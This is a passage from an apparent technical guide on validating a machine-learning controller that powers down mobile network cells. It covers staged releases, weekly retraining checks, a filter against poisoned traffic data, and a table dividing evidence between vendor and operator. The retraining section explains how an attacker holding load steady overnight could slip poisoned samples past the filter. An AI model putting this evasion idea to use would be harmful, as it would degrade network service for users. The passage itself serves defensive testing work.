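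The first release covers 20 cells for two weeks, all in areas that at least one other cell also serves. That gives 280 cell-nights, so even a result with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The release checks the earlier estimates against real service, because the controller now actually switches cells off. It passes if users' measured speeds are within 10 per cent of the estimates, the service limit holds, and dropped calls are no more common than in 20 similar cells without the controller. The operator can then expand to 200 cells and later to 2,000, with the same checks each time.

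### A check before every retraining

The controller will need retraining because traffic changes, and Reiss and colleagues expect the growth of 5G traffic to make old models less accurate. They also suggest resetting the decision threshold every week. Each reset needs the same check as retraining, since a week of poisoned data could shift the threshold even if the model stays the same.

Zheng and Li propose a filter for the training data. It adds up the changes between successive traffic readings in each sample and removes the samples with the largest totals. Loads of 11, 12 and 11 per cent give a total of 2, while 11, 30 and 12 give 37. The filter was among the most effective defences they tested against their own attack. But an attacker who holds the load at 30 per cent all night creates large changes only at the start and end, so most of the night's samples would pass.

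The filter could even cause the more serious failure, because a concert also produces sudden changes. If the filter removes every concert from the history, the model may learn to switch off cells when crowds arrive. Engineers should therefore compare the flagged samples with a calendar of local events before deleting any.

The operator cannot repeat a test of 30,000 cell-nights for every weekly version, so it tests each one on a locked set of 300 busy cell-nights that never enters the training data. A new version passes if it switches off no needed cell in this set and performs no worse than the old version in a short repeat of the attack trials. By the 3/n rule, a pass on all 300 nights only bounds the failure rate on similar nights at 1 per cent, so the operator still depends on the fixed limits between full tests.

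### Dividing the evidence between vendor and operator

The vendor knows how the model works and how it failed during development, while the operator has the local data and knows what it has promised its customers.

| Stage | Vendor supplies | Operator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted harm | Known types of failure and their effect on service | Signed limits, dated before the tests |
| Inputs | Complete list, with the response to missing or false values | Origin of each input and who can change it |
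| Devices needed | Rules for sleeping and waking | Devices per cell at night, estimated hostile share |
| Replay | Model version, training method and data sources | Recorded weeks, results for each cell and week |
| Attack trials | Earlier model versions and their failures | All scenarios tried, including harmless ones, and the worst results |
| Running without control | Each proposed decision with its probability and threshold | Loads that followed, number of independent trials and how it was counted |
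| Hard limits | Test results with the two replacement programs | Chosen values, log of forced wakes |
| Rollback | Restorable copies of every version | Timed drills, stored inputs and training data |
| Release | Record of any change during the trial | Measured speeds, dropped calls and complaints |
| Retraining | Description of changes to the model or method | Removed data with reasons, locked-set results, name of the approver |

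Vendors may be reluctant to hand over earlier versions and their failures because these reveal how they develop their products. An independent laboratory could run that part of the attack trials under a confidentiality agreement and give the operator the dangerous scenarios it finds. The operator would then replay them on its own data.

The contract should also specify which changes require a new test. A version retrained with the same inputs and method needs only the retraining check. If an update adds an input, the operator has to return to the list of who can influence what and repeat every later stage that the new input affects.
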